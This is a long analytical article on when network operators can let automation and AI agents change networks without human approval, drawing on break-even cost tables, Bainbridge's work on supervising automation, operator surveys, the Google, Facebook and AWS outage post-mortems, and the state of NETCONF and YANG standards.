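O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. Events in networks often meet neither condition.

An error may affect many devices at once. If one wrong setting goes to 100 sites and costs $50,000 at each, the loss is again $5 million, and a four-year trial is again needed. Operators can limit the loss by trying a change on a few devices first and stopping if those devices perform worse. Even 75,000 past runs provide little evidence about a rare fault if most of them involved the same few faults.

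Over four years, the supplier will probably update the software many times and the operator will replace equipment, and each major change weakens the earlier evidence. An operator might therefore never gather enough evidence to meet a bar of 1 in 25,000. Gabriele Di Piazza of the software company Blue Planet told Fierce Network that operators could validate older machine-learning systems over time, but that with AI agents "you need to restart the level of trust".

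Slow approvals, by contrast, strengthen the case for unattended action. If a fault costs $1,000 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to approve the repair, the true cost of approval is $10,200. Unattended action is then worthwhile at a much higher error rate, even without rollback.

| Case | Cost of approval | Loss from an error | Highest acceptable p | Clean runs needed | Time at 50 a day |
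|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | $200 | $5 million | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | 4 years |
| Reliable rollback | $200 | $50,000 | 1 in 250 | 750 | 15 days |
| Rollback that fails once in 100 times | $200 | $99,500 | 1 in 498 | 1,493 | 30 days |
| No rollback, but approval delays an urgent repair | $10,200 | $5 million | 1 in 490 | 1,471 | 29 days |

These results differ too much to support a useful general answer about whether operators should trust closed loops. It could make sense to let the same software act without approval on one job but not on another.

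### The supervisor's impossible task

The calculation also treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it probably isn't. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how people supervise automated factories and also drew examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining job is usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

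Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Having them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also difficult. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may no longer be good at running it. Supervisors also lack current knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act suddenly has no time to do this, and the situation is likely to be unusual, since otherwise the machine would have handled it.

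Bainbridge's strongest objection is to approval itself. Companies install an automatic controller because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. If human judgement isn't good enough to make the decision, a human reviewer has no sound way to tell which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called the reviewer's job "an impossible task". A company can make the computer decide more slowly and by methods that people can follow, but it then loses some of the benefit.

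The half-hour limit may not apply directly to network staff, who don't usually sit in front of quiet displays. Many receive more alerts than they can handle. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) reported that an average organisation receives about 4,100 alerts a day, that one person can close about 21, and that staff close 46% without investigating them. Cisco sells software for this problem, but *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) also says that security staff may ignore even correct alerts because they are overloaded and don't trust the model.

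The same can happen to approval requests. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents in network operations, lists fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust and unclear ownership as reasons human approval may fail. It recommends sending fewer uninformative requests and showing clearly what a change will affect and which checks it failed. The survey found no study devoted to how people supervise such agents over long periods of live use, so nobody has good figures for how many errors reviewers catch.

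The decision depends heavily on what share of harmful changes reviewers catch. If they catch nine in ten, p is close to the software's error rate. If they approve almost everything and catch one in ten, the software could make nine times as many errors before the approval step was worth its cost. Removing an ineffective approval step saves money but doesn't make the software safer.

Unattended action may also make future errors more expensive. Staff who lose practice take longer to repair the failures that the software can't handle, which raises L. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested using simulators or letting staff control the process by hand for a short period each shift. An operator that expects to save all of its supervisors' wages has therefore probably overestimated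 the gain.

### How administrators manage risk

Bainbridge wrote about factories, but IBM researchers found related problems in data centres. For *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Rob Barrett and his colleagues observed database and web administrators at work during visits of three to five days and recorded nearly 200 hours of video.

The administrators were careful with live systems. They might spend a week preparing to type a few commands. They rehearsed on test machines, and one site had four levels of servers, from a sandbox with no data to the live system.

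In one rehearsal, an administrator accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing a script. The script stopped halfway, and she and a colleague believed it had created a faulty table in the database. They tried one command after another to delete the table before realising that it did not exist. It took them over an hour to return the system to its starting point.

They misjudged the state of the system, and people who only supervise software are especially likely to make that kind of mistake. The researchers warned that automation tends to make operators passive and hide details from them. Automation lowers operators' workload in normal times but raises it in a crisis, when they must quickly understand a system in an unexpected state. Even without much automation, one administrator thought the team would be lost if people had to understand the whole system before they could run it.

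Barrett and his colleagues recommended realistic test systems, quick undo, and a warning before any command that cannot be undone. Like Kephart and Chess, they wanted new automation to start by making recommendations. They also warned that a change to a policy governing many components could have unexpected effects even if everyone carried it out perfectly.

The administrators' habits suggest that they cared both about how often a tool was right and about whether they could check it. Some preferred typed commands to graphical displays because they had seen the displays show out-of-date information. But the study covered a small number of people at large IBM service centres, mostly using ordinary tools. It can explain why administrators might hesitate to let software act without approval, though it includes no observations of them making that decision.

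### Who takes the blame

It could be rational for a manager to keep the approval step even if that costs the company money. The company keeps the savings from removing it, while the manager may take much of the blame for a serious outage. If that risk makes a $5 million loss feel like $20 million to the manager, the acceptable error rate falls to 1 in 100,000. The operator would then need 300,000 clean runs, or more than 16 years at 50 a day.

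*From Reactive to Autonomous* describes a related double standard. Organisations treat human errors as chances to learn but AI errors as system failures, and they focus on the worst thing the AI could do. The paper calls lack of trust the hardest barrier to overcome, harder than the technical ones. This judgement is based on practitioners' experience, not a measured comparison, but managers have a clear incentive to be wary of delegating decisions to software. If the software makes a mistake, the manager has to explain why nobody was checking, whereas an engineer who makes one can explain it and promise to be more careful.

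*Landing AI on Networks* (2022), which gives an equipment maker's view, acknowledges that most AI decisions in running a network don't dramatically affect anyone's life, but argues that somebody must still be able to account for them commercially, and possibly legally. A record of the evidence, the decision and who set the limits would help with this, whether or not anyone approved the individual change.

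Regulation adds to the pressure for oversight, but it doesn't necessarily require approval. Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure are high-risk and must be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. Many tools for tuning networks would probably fall outside that category. Fierce Network reported that an industry speaker at the FutureNet World conference said telecoms is critical infrastructure and people must always be able to oversee AI and change what it does. An operator can meet that condition with a closed loop, as long as its staff can see what the software has done and override it.

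### What operations staff say

Survey results on trust are mixed, partly because their questions differ. For *AI-Driven NetOps*, McGillicuddy (2026) surveyed 458 people who work with network management tools at companies in North America and Europe. Only 31% completely trusted the information from their AI tools, and 64% trusted it somewhat. Yet 48% wanted extensive use of AI to change the network without human involvement, 50% wanted this only for low-risk operations, and 2% rejected it.

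The preference for low-risk operations is consistent with the break-even calculation. Respondents who trusted their tools more also wanted more autonomy, and 69% of those with complete trust wanted extensive unattended action. But trust didn't depend simply on a lack of errors. Nearly half of all respondents said their tools gave mistaken insights somewhat or very often, and those with completely successful projects reported frequent errors about as often as those with partly successful ones. McGillicuddy suggested that the successful teams may be better at detecting mistakes and learning from them.

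In interviews, several network staff were reluctant to let AI change settings on its own. An architect at a retailer would not let AI decide on a configuration change but was happy for it to check the network before and after one. Another, at a media company, said, "I'm not ready for AI to go loose and fix the problem." A third described a network of 40,000 sites that were supposed to be identical. He thought closed loops could work if the sites really were identical, but site managers kept moving cables and adding unauthorised hardware.

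*AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025), a survey of telecom operators, found that 24% of 84 respondents considered trust in AI models, along with their accuracy and explainability, the biggest obstacle to using AI in monitoring and repair, while 37% chose the complexity of integration. In a separate question, 37% described cultural resistance to automation as a significant challenge.

Brown also reported that 64% of respondents were unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation, or planned to do so in two to three years. Most of this group seem to have planned to deploy it slightly later rather than not at all, because about a third of respondents planned to deploy AI agents for closed loops within one year, and roughly another 40% within two. Such plans deserve some scepticism, since van der Lande, Kiritharan and Chakravarty (2022), in *Survey results report on OSS closed-loop automation*,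 had already found that every operator they surveyed thought closed loops feasible in the medium term.

The most enthusiastic result came from Cisco's 2026 survey of 1,396 people, in which 80% said they were comfortable with high or full autonomy on live networks and 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. But the respondents' conditions included approval gates, and a system that waits for approval is not acting unattended. Cisco's Tom Foottit described telecom customers as more cautious. "Most of our customers want to see that open loop," he said in RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026), explaining that they wanted to validate a recommendation before applying it.

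Some surveys gave respondents little chance to report distrust. TM Forum's December 2024 survey listed eleven obstacles, including integration, budget and skills, but not trust or the fear of outages. A third of respondents did say elsewhere that generative AI was either too immature for network operations or unsuitable for the most critical ones.

Companies that sell automation ran or sponsored nearly all these surveys, which record attitudes and plans. They suggest only that few network staff reject unattended action altogether, and that many want to confine it to jobs where a mistake would do little harm.

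### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Staff also have technical grounds for caution. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* (2017) found few machine-learning tools in live networks despite extensive academic research. It attributed this to the serious consequences of errors, a lack of training data, and the difficulty of working out what results meant for network operators. It also warned researchers that operators might have simpler tools that worked just as well. Operators have introduced far more AI since then, but a model that does well in tests can still fall short in live networks.

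One cause is that a model can rely on patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. *Landing AI on Networks* cites research showing that some models were accurate "for the wrong reasons", and warns that such discoveries can quickly destroy trust. Suppose all the attacks in a set of training data came from one computer. A model could identify every attack by learning that computer's address, score perfectly on test data from the same source, and then miss an attack from any other computer. Even a long record of success on such data would be weak evidence that the model could detect other attacks.

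Researchers have often proposed explanations as the remedy. *Two Decades of AI4NETS* (2020) argued that people who cannot understand a model's decisions will not trust it and so will not use it. That may be too strong. In Brown's survey, explainable AI was among the least popular ways of establishing trust. By comparison, 58% of respondents were gradually increasing automation under human oversight, and 55% were simulating changes on a virtual copy of the network. McGillicuddy's respondents were more interested in seeing which data an AI tool had used than in reading its plain-language explanation.

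They have good reason to prefer evidence they can check. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (2026) points out that an explanation can describe a decision without showing that the reasoning is sound. It proposes using the explanation to test the decision. When a model is uncertain, the software identifies the factors that most influenced the decision and accepts it only if they consistently support it and make sense for the network. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) adds that better explanations don't make a system fit to change a network unless it also has independent checks, limits on its authority and a means of recovery.

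### When caution costs more than the risk

Supporters of closed loops reply that people make mistakes too. A university's network tools director told McGillicuddy that AI might not be perfect, but that "human error is always a higher risk than automation". Ciena's *Omdia survey results* reports that 48% of the operators surveyed expected AI to reduce human error in their transport networks, one of the two most common expected benefits. *From Reactive to Autonomous* argues more broadly that organisations resist delegating decisions even when the AI performs better than their staff.

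The reply is strong against companies that keep doing everything by hand, but weaker against those that let software propose changes and have people approve them. Suppose that staff working by hand make a harmful error once in 1,000 changes, that the software makes one in 5,000, and that reviewers catch half of the software's errors. Manual work and approval each cost $200 per change. The average cost of a change, including losses from errors, is then:

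| Method | If an error costs $5 million | If rollback limits the loss to $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make the change by hand | $5,200 | $250 |
| Software proposes, staff approve | $700 | $205 |
| Software acts unattended | $1,000 | $10 |

Without rollback, manual work costs more than five times as much as letting the software act, with or without approval, so an operator that waits for perfect software spends far more than it needs to. The cheapest method in this case is to let the software act with approval. With rollback, unattended action is cheapest by a wide margin, although the software is no more accurate.

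An infrastructure manager at an energy company told McGillicuddy he was "50/50" on autonomous networks. He attributed all his company's network outages to human error and would have liked AI to take over that part of the work. But one outage began when an engineer in a test environment wrote a bad firewall rule that brought down the network. The manager didn't know how AI could have prevented it, and several people had to work together to find the solution.

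## Outages in which automation played a part

The energy company's manager blamed people for all of his outages. At companies that automate far more, software has also caused or worsened some very large outages. Google, Facebook and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have each published an account of one. The companies chose what to leave out, but the accounts show what the software did and why the safeguards failed.

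### Google Cloud, June 2019

Google's data centres regularly need maintenance, such as work on the power supply. Before the work starts, cluster management software, which assigns jobs to machines, clears the machines involved. A label on each job determines whether the software moves it elsewhere or stops it until the work is over.

On 2 June 2019, maintenance software stopped the programs that control Google's network in several places at once. Google Cloud (2019) traced this to two settings and a bug. One setting allowed the software to stop the network control jobs during maintenance, and the other made the clusters running those jobs eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. Google called both settings "normally-benign", but the bug let the software shut down several independent clusters in one operation, even if they were in different cities.

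Maintenance began at one location at 11:45 Pacific time. Google had designed the network to keep running for a while on its last instructions if the control programs stopped, and it did so for a few minutes. Then the affected locations lost routes to each other, and traffic congested the remaining links.

Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools shared the congested network with everyone else's traffic. Some engineers had to travel to secure facilities. By 13:01 they had found the cause and halted the automation. Halting it did not restore the network, because the control programs had lost their configuration data when they stopped, and engineers had to rebuild that data. Full service returned at 16:10, 4 hours and 25 minutes after the outage began. Diagnosis had taken 76 minutes of that time.

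Customers' virtual machines in four cloud regions were unreachable throughout the outage. Google Cloud estimated that about 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts. Google Search, which needs little capacity, slowed only briefly while it switched to other regions.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private backbone network, and engineers often take part of it offline for repairs or upgrades. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check the network's spare capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug let this one through.

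Facebook (2021) did not say whether a person or a script issued the command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company declined to add anything. A person may have typed the command that started the outage, so it is weaker evidence against unattended action than Google's outage.

An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell other networks how to reach them. The rule makes a site withdraw its BGP announcement if it loses contact with the data centres, so that when one site has a bad connection, users can go to another. This time all the sites lost contact together and withdrew their announcements, so nobody could find Facebook's DNS servers, although the servers still worked.

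The withdrawals probably made little immediate difference to users, who could not have loaded much without the data centres anyway. They mattered more to the engineers, because many of the internal tools for investigating outages also needed DNS. Facebook's separate "out-of-band" network for reaching its equipment in emergencies was down too. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by a reliability engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

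Restarting was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had experience with restarts from Facebook's regular "storm" drills, which took a service or a whole region offline but had never simulated the loss of the backbone. They brought services back gradually without another large failure.

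### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, an AWS database service. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that direct requests to working equipment. Software constantly updates these records as capacity changes and hardware fails, which people could hardly do by hand.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. A Planner decides which equipment should receive traffic and writes a new plan from time to time. Three copies of an Enactor, in separate groups of data centres, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors collided. With invented plan numbers, the sequence went like this:

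1. Enactor A picks up plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It starts updating the records but runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B takes plan 110, applies it quickly everywhere, and starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
3. Enactor A finally reaches the service's main record and overwrites plan 110 with plan 100. It checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check is now out of date.
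4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now the live plan for the main record, so the record loses all its addresses.

The database in northern Virginia was still running, but nobody could make a new connection to it through its main address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They found the problem 50 minutes into the outage and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after it began.

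AWS's problems continued for almost 12 more hours. The software that manages its rental servers checks in with each physical machine every few minutes, and those checks needed the database. When the database came back, the software had to re-establish contact with so many machines that its attempts timed out and were queued again, and it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines.

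A further backlog then delayed network settings for newly started servers. Some servers failed automatic health checks before their settings arrived, and the software responded by taking working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m. AWS said the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14.5 hours after it began. Roughly 82% of that time came after engineers had corrected the original fault.

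### Why small faults became large outages

All three companies had backup equipment, but backups help most when faults are independent. Google ran several cluster managers at each location so that one could fail harmlessly, but a single maintenance program shut them down together. AWS's three Enactors were in separate places but followed the same logic and changed the same records. Running several copies protected the service against a broken machine, but it also made it possible for the copies to interfere with each other.

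Software that reacts automatically when sites or servers appear unhealthy caused similar trouble at Facebook and AWS. Removing one faulty site or server improves the service, but if a shared problem makes everything look faulty, the same program removes capacity that customers still need. The designers had to decide what the software should do when nearly all its readings are bad. A person might well have suspected the readings or the network before shutting everything down.

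The companies' recovery tools also depended on what had failed. Google's tools needed the congested network, Facebook's needed DNS, and AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery. The IETF's engineers had designed their control plane to avoid this problem, but Facebook's experience suggests that even a separate emergency network does not fully solve it.

There is less evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge's argument would predict among engineers. None of the three accounts mentions it, though companies might be reluctant to admit it. Engineers at Google and AWS identified the causes fairly quickly but struggled more with recoveries that they had apparently never practised, which is a different problem from losing a skill. Facebook's drills support Bainbridge's advice on training, since the part of the recovery that its engineers had rehearsed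 went well.

Human approval would probably not have prevented the AWS outage, because each plan was reasonable when the Planner wrote it and the danger came from the order in which two programs finished. At Google, a reviewer might have noticed jobs from several locations on a list that should have covered only one, but a firm limit on how many locations one program could change at once would have been more dependable. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues at Google (2024) similarly judged that proper separation between clusters could have confined the 2019 outage to one of them.

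These cases also qualify the argument that good rollback makes unattended action safe. Google's engineers stopped the faulty automation after 76 minutes, and AWS's engineers restored the missing records in under three hours, but both teams then had to repair damage that had spread to other systems. A company that estimates its losses from the time needed to undo a change could greatly underestimate them.

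### What causes outages in general

Famous outages can't show whether automation makes outages more or less common, because post-mortems don't cover the changes that software made correctly. Studies of many outages are more useful, although they count different things.

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 post-mortems from two years of failures in Google's networks. In nearly 70 cases, planned management work, such as upgrading a router or installing new software, was in progress on the equipment that failed. Nearly 35 failures involved software bugs, and a failure could belong to both groups. The planned work was not always the cause, but the figure suggests that changing a network is one of the riskiest things a company can do to it.

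| Source | Outages covered | Related to changes or maintenance | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govindan and colleagues | 103 large failures in Google's networks | About 68% had an operation in progress | No single figure |
| Liu and colleagues | Google's data-centre networks since 2018 | At least 58% | No single figure |
| *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* | Network incidents in Facebook's data centres | Maintenance 17%; misconfiguration and software bugs together 25% | 13% |
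| Donnellan and colleagues | Network outages at 122 organisations | 41% named configuration or change management | 34% |

The figures for Facebook come from *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which counted an incident with several causes under each of them. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reported a survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Respondents could choose up to three common causes, so the percentages are not shares of outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined failure reports that Microsoft and Google published about their clouds in 2020. It found that configuration errors were the leading cause, by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions.

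Changes therefore cause more trouble than broken hardware in most of these studies, but none of them separates changes made by people from changes made by software. The usual labels can hide the difference. Donnellan and colleagues list the cause of the 2025 AWS outage as "Networking system/configuration error", although two programs together produced it. In the same survey, 92% of respondents considered human error at least a minor contributor to their serious outages. A bug that someone should have caught in testing can count as human error too, so the 92% figure doesn't show how often people typed the wrong command.

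Even if every outage could be attributed to either software or people, comparing their risk would also require the number of changes each made. Suppose software makes 90% of a company's changes and causes 60% of its change-related outages, while people make the other 10% and cause 40%. A manual change is then six times as likely to cause an outage, even though software causes most of them. Google's data don't permit this calculation. Govindan and colleagues reported 58 scheduled operations in a typical week but warned against deriving a failure rate from them, because the post-mortems covered only new kinds of failure and the count left out some automated operations.

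"Evolve or Die", a 2016 paper on failures in Google's networks, argues that partial automation generally increased availability but could cause large failures. In one case, engineers changed how the network grouped its links but didn't update a script that took equipment out of service and returned it. The script then cut a whole cluster off from both of Google's long-distance networks. People also made large mistakes. Engineers planning work on a cluster's power supply expected to lose about 30% of its network capacity and lost more than half. Google eventually replaced such manual estimates with an automated tool.

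Outages have become less common while automation has spread. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the share of data-centre operators reporting an outage with some impact in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. The Uptime Institute suggests automatic failover as one possible reason why more respondents have recently reported no service outages at all. Operators also improved their power systems and monitoring over the period. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, which also leaves the role of automation unclear.

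### What the companies changed afterwards

Google and AWS both switched off the automation that had failed, but planned to turn it back on. Google Cloud said it would re-enable its maintenance software after adding safeguards to keep it from stopping jobs in several locations at the same time. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections before re-enabling them. It restored the automatic response to failed health checks the same afternoon and said it would limit how much capacity that response could remove from a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers.

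Facebook promised better testing and drills, including ways to simulate the loss of its backbone. It did not announce any reduction in automation. The drills continue, and Meta (2026) described a version that cuts a data centre's power without warning.

Google has published the most evidence about what happened next. Liu and colleagues describe a layer of software that Google placed between the programs that plan changes and the network itself. For example, before a program reconfigures some of the links that connect a data centre to the outside world, it must send the layer a request to move traffic off them. The layer rejects the request if too little capacity would remain or if too many other places are undergoing similar work. It checks the network's health before and during the change, and can put the traffic back if it detects a problem while still moving it. People still approve new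 equipment purchases and connect the cables, but they don't have to approve each configuration change.

The layer has since contained a fault much like the one in 2019. A bug changed the records of how every cluster worldwide should be set up, and automation started a huge number of operations to make the networks match. The layer let only a few through, which caused no congestion, and alerted staff to the unusual backlog.

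Google introduced these limits in stages over several years. The figures below cover incidents that management operations triggered, adjusted for the size of the network, with 2018 set at 1:

| Year | Incidents | Total duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 2.36 | 5.96 |
| 2020 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2021 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2022 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Between 2018 and 2022, incidents at Google fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. The very bad year in between doesn't affect this comparison. Google had no control group, and the engineers who built the system also evaluated it. They argue that the system was the company's main investment in reliability during the period, which makes it a plausible cause of most of the improvement. They also reviewed past outages and judged that 84% would have been prevented or reduced by at least one of the system's protections, though such judgements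 are easier to make in hindsight.

The large outage in 2019 accounted for 73% of the total duration over the five years. This matters for the break-even calculation because a company could automate for years before suffering the loss that dominates its average. An estimate of L based only on Google's experience in 2018 would have been very misleading.

The limits require Google to keep a quarter of the capacity in reserve in most parts of these networks, with four independent sections where three would carry the traffic. The safety rules can also block a program indefinitely unless a person intervenes. Some failures still occur despite the rules, as when technicians unplugged cables that were carrying traffic. Google also provides emergency tools that work without its normal systems, but Liu and colleagues worry that engineers use them so rarely that bugs may go unnoticed until an emergency.

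Govindan and colleagues reported that a badly written instruction at Google once took hundreds of devices out of service when the engineer meant to remove two. Google then began to require two lists, from separate sources, for changes that could affect many devices. One names the devices to remove and the other names the devices to leave alone. The software rejects the change if the lists conflict.

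These companies responded to failures mostly by restricting how far automation could reach. That is good evidence that companies can keep letting automation act unattended after a serious outage, but these companies also had little choice. Each of Google's data-centre networks averaged one hardware repair every 35 minutes, and a company that makes far fewer changes could more easily return to manual work. Google also had the advantage of designing much of its own equipment and software. Govindan and colleagues found that Google's engineers could assess the risk of a change substantially better on the networks Google had built itself than on the one that used commercial routers, whose internal workings they could not see.

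## Mixed equipment, integration and cost

Google designed much of its own equipment, but most network operators buy routers, switches and base stations from several makers and keep them for years. To run a closed loop on such a network, software must be able to read each device's state, change its settings and check the result. Even excellent software will make bad repairs if its readings are wrong.

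Engineers mostly configure devices through a command line, typing instructions and reading text replies. Suppose one maker's routers report a working link as "up" and another's report it as "active". An engineer understands both, but a script that searches for "up" will count all the second maker's links as broken, and a closed loop that relies on the script may move traffic off healthy links. The first maker could cause the same problem by changing the word in a software update.

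### What operators asked for in 2002

Operators already knew this problem well in June 2002, when the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises the IETF on long-term design, invited them to a three-day workshop with protocol designers. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) records the discussion.

In the late 1980s, the IETF created the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) for managing devices by software. Operators used it widely to monitor equipment but seldom to configure it. Manufacturers usually left some of a router's settings out of its SNMP interface, and SNMP support for new features could arrive years late. SNMP requests also sometimes crashed a device or returned wrong data. Many operators therefore generated command-line instructions from a central database, although the same command could behave differently on two devices from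 the same manufacturer.

The operators drew up 14 requirements and put ease of use at the top. Several of the others are things a closed loop needs. Operators wanted to distinguish the settings an administrator had chosen from those a device had learned, for example from a routing protocol. They wanted software to work out the smallest set of changes needed to turn one configuration into another. They also wanted to change several devices in a single transaction, and to save and restore whole configurations.

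The workshop concluded that operators would not use a software interface unless it covered everything a device could do, since they would have to return to the command line for anything it lacked. Even small gaps matter. If an interface covers 95% of a router's settings and a new service needs 20 settings chosen at random, the chance that it covers all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Makers presumably cover the common settings first, so the real chance is higher, but if even one setting is missing, the service still needs an engineer or a special script.

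### NETCONF and YANG

The IETF later developed two standards for configuring devices. The Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF) carries settings to and from a device in a structured form. YANG is a language for describing which settings a device has and which values each one accepts. Hardaker and Dhody (2026), in *Report from the IAB Workshop on the Next Era of Network Management*, say the 2002 requirements played an important part in the development of both.

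On a device that supports NETCONF's main options, a change works like this:

1. The management software finds out which YANG descriptions, called models, the device supports.
2. It locks the configuration so that nobody else can alter it, and writes the new settings into a draft copy.
3. The device checks the draft against its models and rejects it if a value is invalid.
4. The device activates the draft for a trial period. If the software doesn't confirm the change in time, perhaps because the change has cut its connection, the device restores the old settings.

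Automatic rollback of this kind makes unattended action much easier to justify. But the check in the third step tests only whether the settings are valid, and valid settings can still send traffic the wrong way.

YANG also leaves makers free to describe the same setting differently. One might list a link's speed under the port, and another under the cable type. Software that manages both needs a translation for each, unless the makers adopt a common model. The IETF has written such models, and so has OpenConfig, a group that network operators set up for the purpose. Most makers also have their own.

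### What had changed by 2024

In December 2024 the IAB held a second workshop, online, to review the results and ask what had kept operators from using these tools more widely. The report, by Hardaker and Dhody, records what participants said without trying to verify it, but many of them ran networks or built the software.

Participants said that equipment makers had not widely implemented the IETF's models for devices, though its models for networks and services had done better. Deutsche Telekom's engineers reported that OpenConfig's device models lacked features and stability, and that the makers' own models were often more flexible and arrived sooner. The functions available to software through the models also varied by maker, and often fell short of what an engineer could do on the command line. NETCONF and YANG still did not fully cover many devices, and the 2002 workshop had warned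 that operators would not use an interface with incomplete coverage.

In a survey for the workshop, Ansible and the command line were the most popular configuration tools. Ansible is open-source software that carries out a prepared list of changes on many devices. Its popularity shows that operators do automate, but an engineer typically writes the list and decides when to run it. The result doesn't mean that respondents had rejected the newer standards, because Ansible can send changes through NETCONF, their preferred configuration protocol. Hardaker and Dhody give no percentages, so the size of the command line's lead is unclear.

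Tools for reading devices had progressed less than tools for changing them. Deutsche Telekom's engineers found YANG models good for setting up services but not yet dependable enough for checking the result. Operators made little use of NETCONF and YANG for monitoring and still relied heavily on SNMP. Many systems polled devices at intervals because devices that report changes immediately were not yet widely available. A closed loop needs fresh readings to detect when a repair has failed, so weak monitoring matters more for unattended action than for ordinary scripts.

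The participants did agree that managing networks through models generally succeeds where operators can use it. Some considered NETCONF a success in larger networks, while many operators said they still needed the command line and scripts. One popular proposal was to put adapters outside the devices to translate a standard model into each maker's own. Adapters would let makers keep adding features at their own pace, but somebody has to write and maintain them, which language models might make cheaper. Some settings also have no equivalent to translate into.

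### Support systems and their records

Even with access to every device, the software would still need records of which customer uses which port and what that customer has ordered. Operators keep these records in their operations and business support systems, which handle inventory, faults, orders and billing. Many of these systems are old, and different departments bought them for different purposes.

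Suppose the inventory lists a port as free because a technician connected a customer to it and forgot to update the record. Software filling a new order assigns the port to someone else and cuts the first customer off. The checks in NETCONF would not catch the error because the instruction to the router was valid. An engineer who looked at the port first might have noticed the traffic on it.

Susan White of Netcracker, which sells support systems, told Fierce Network that operators with outdated and inconsistent inventories will give AI agents incorrect information. TM Forum's *Agents of Change Report* adds that older support systems often can't supply live data. In TM Forum's 2026 survey, 61% of respondents rated data quality as very challenging, and 45% said the same of data silos. Operators can also have a great many systems. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that telecom companies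 used an average of 107 products from 39 suppliers for security alone.

An operator can replace these systems, which is expensive, slow and risky, or add new software on top of them. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet told Fierce Network that operators "aren't good at ripping and replacing" and are better at building on what they have. Roy Chua, an analyst at AvidThink, considered layering necessary for some companies because their old systems contain working modules that they wrote for particular customers. Layering also gives them time to replace the old parts gradually. But Anderson warned that AI added on top often inherits the old systems' scattered data. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza said that "you cannot just layer things on top", because treating AI agents as an add-on risks delaying real progress.

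Vendors on both sides of the debate over replacing operators' support systems have products to sell. Blue Planet and Netcracker offer modern systems, and Amdocs offers an AI layer that sits on top of existing ones. Bain & Company's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, a study with TM Forum, calls it a common misconception that operators must replace everything, and recommends adding automation to existing systems step by step. That seems right for software that only diagnoses faults or advises staff, because an engineer can catch a bad record. Software that fills orders unattended needs accurate records, and a new system won't supply them if the operator copies the old errors into it. With either option, someone has to check the inventory against the real network.

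### When automation saves money

IBM promoted self-management partly as a way to cut costs, but two of its own researchers, Brown and Hellerstein, doubted that automation always did so. Their paper *Reducing the Cost of IT Operations* examined how several data centres installed software on their servers in the early years of the programme. To automate an installation, someone had to prepare a package containing the software and exact instructions for installing it. Staff also had to maintain the system that distributed the packages and deal with its failures.

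Automation pays only if the company repeats the task often enough:

N > F / (m − a)

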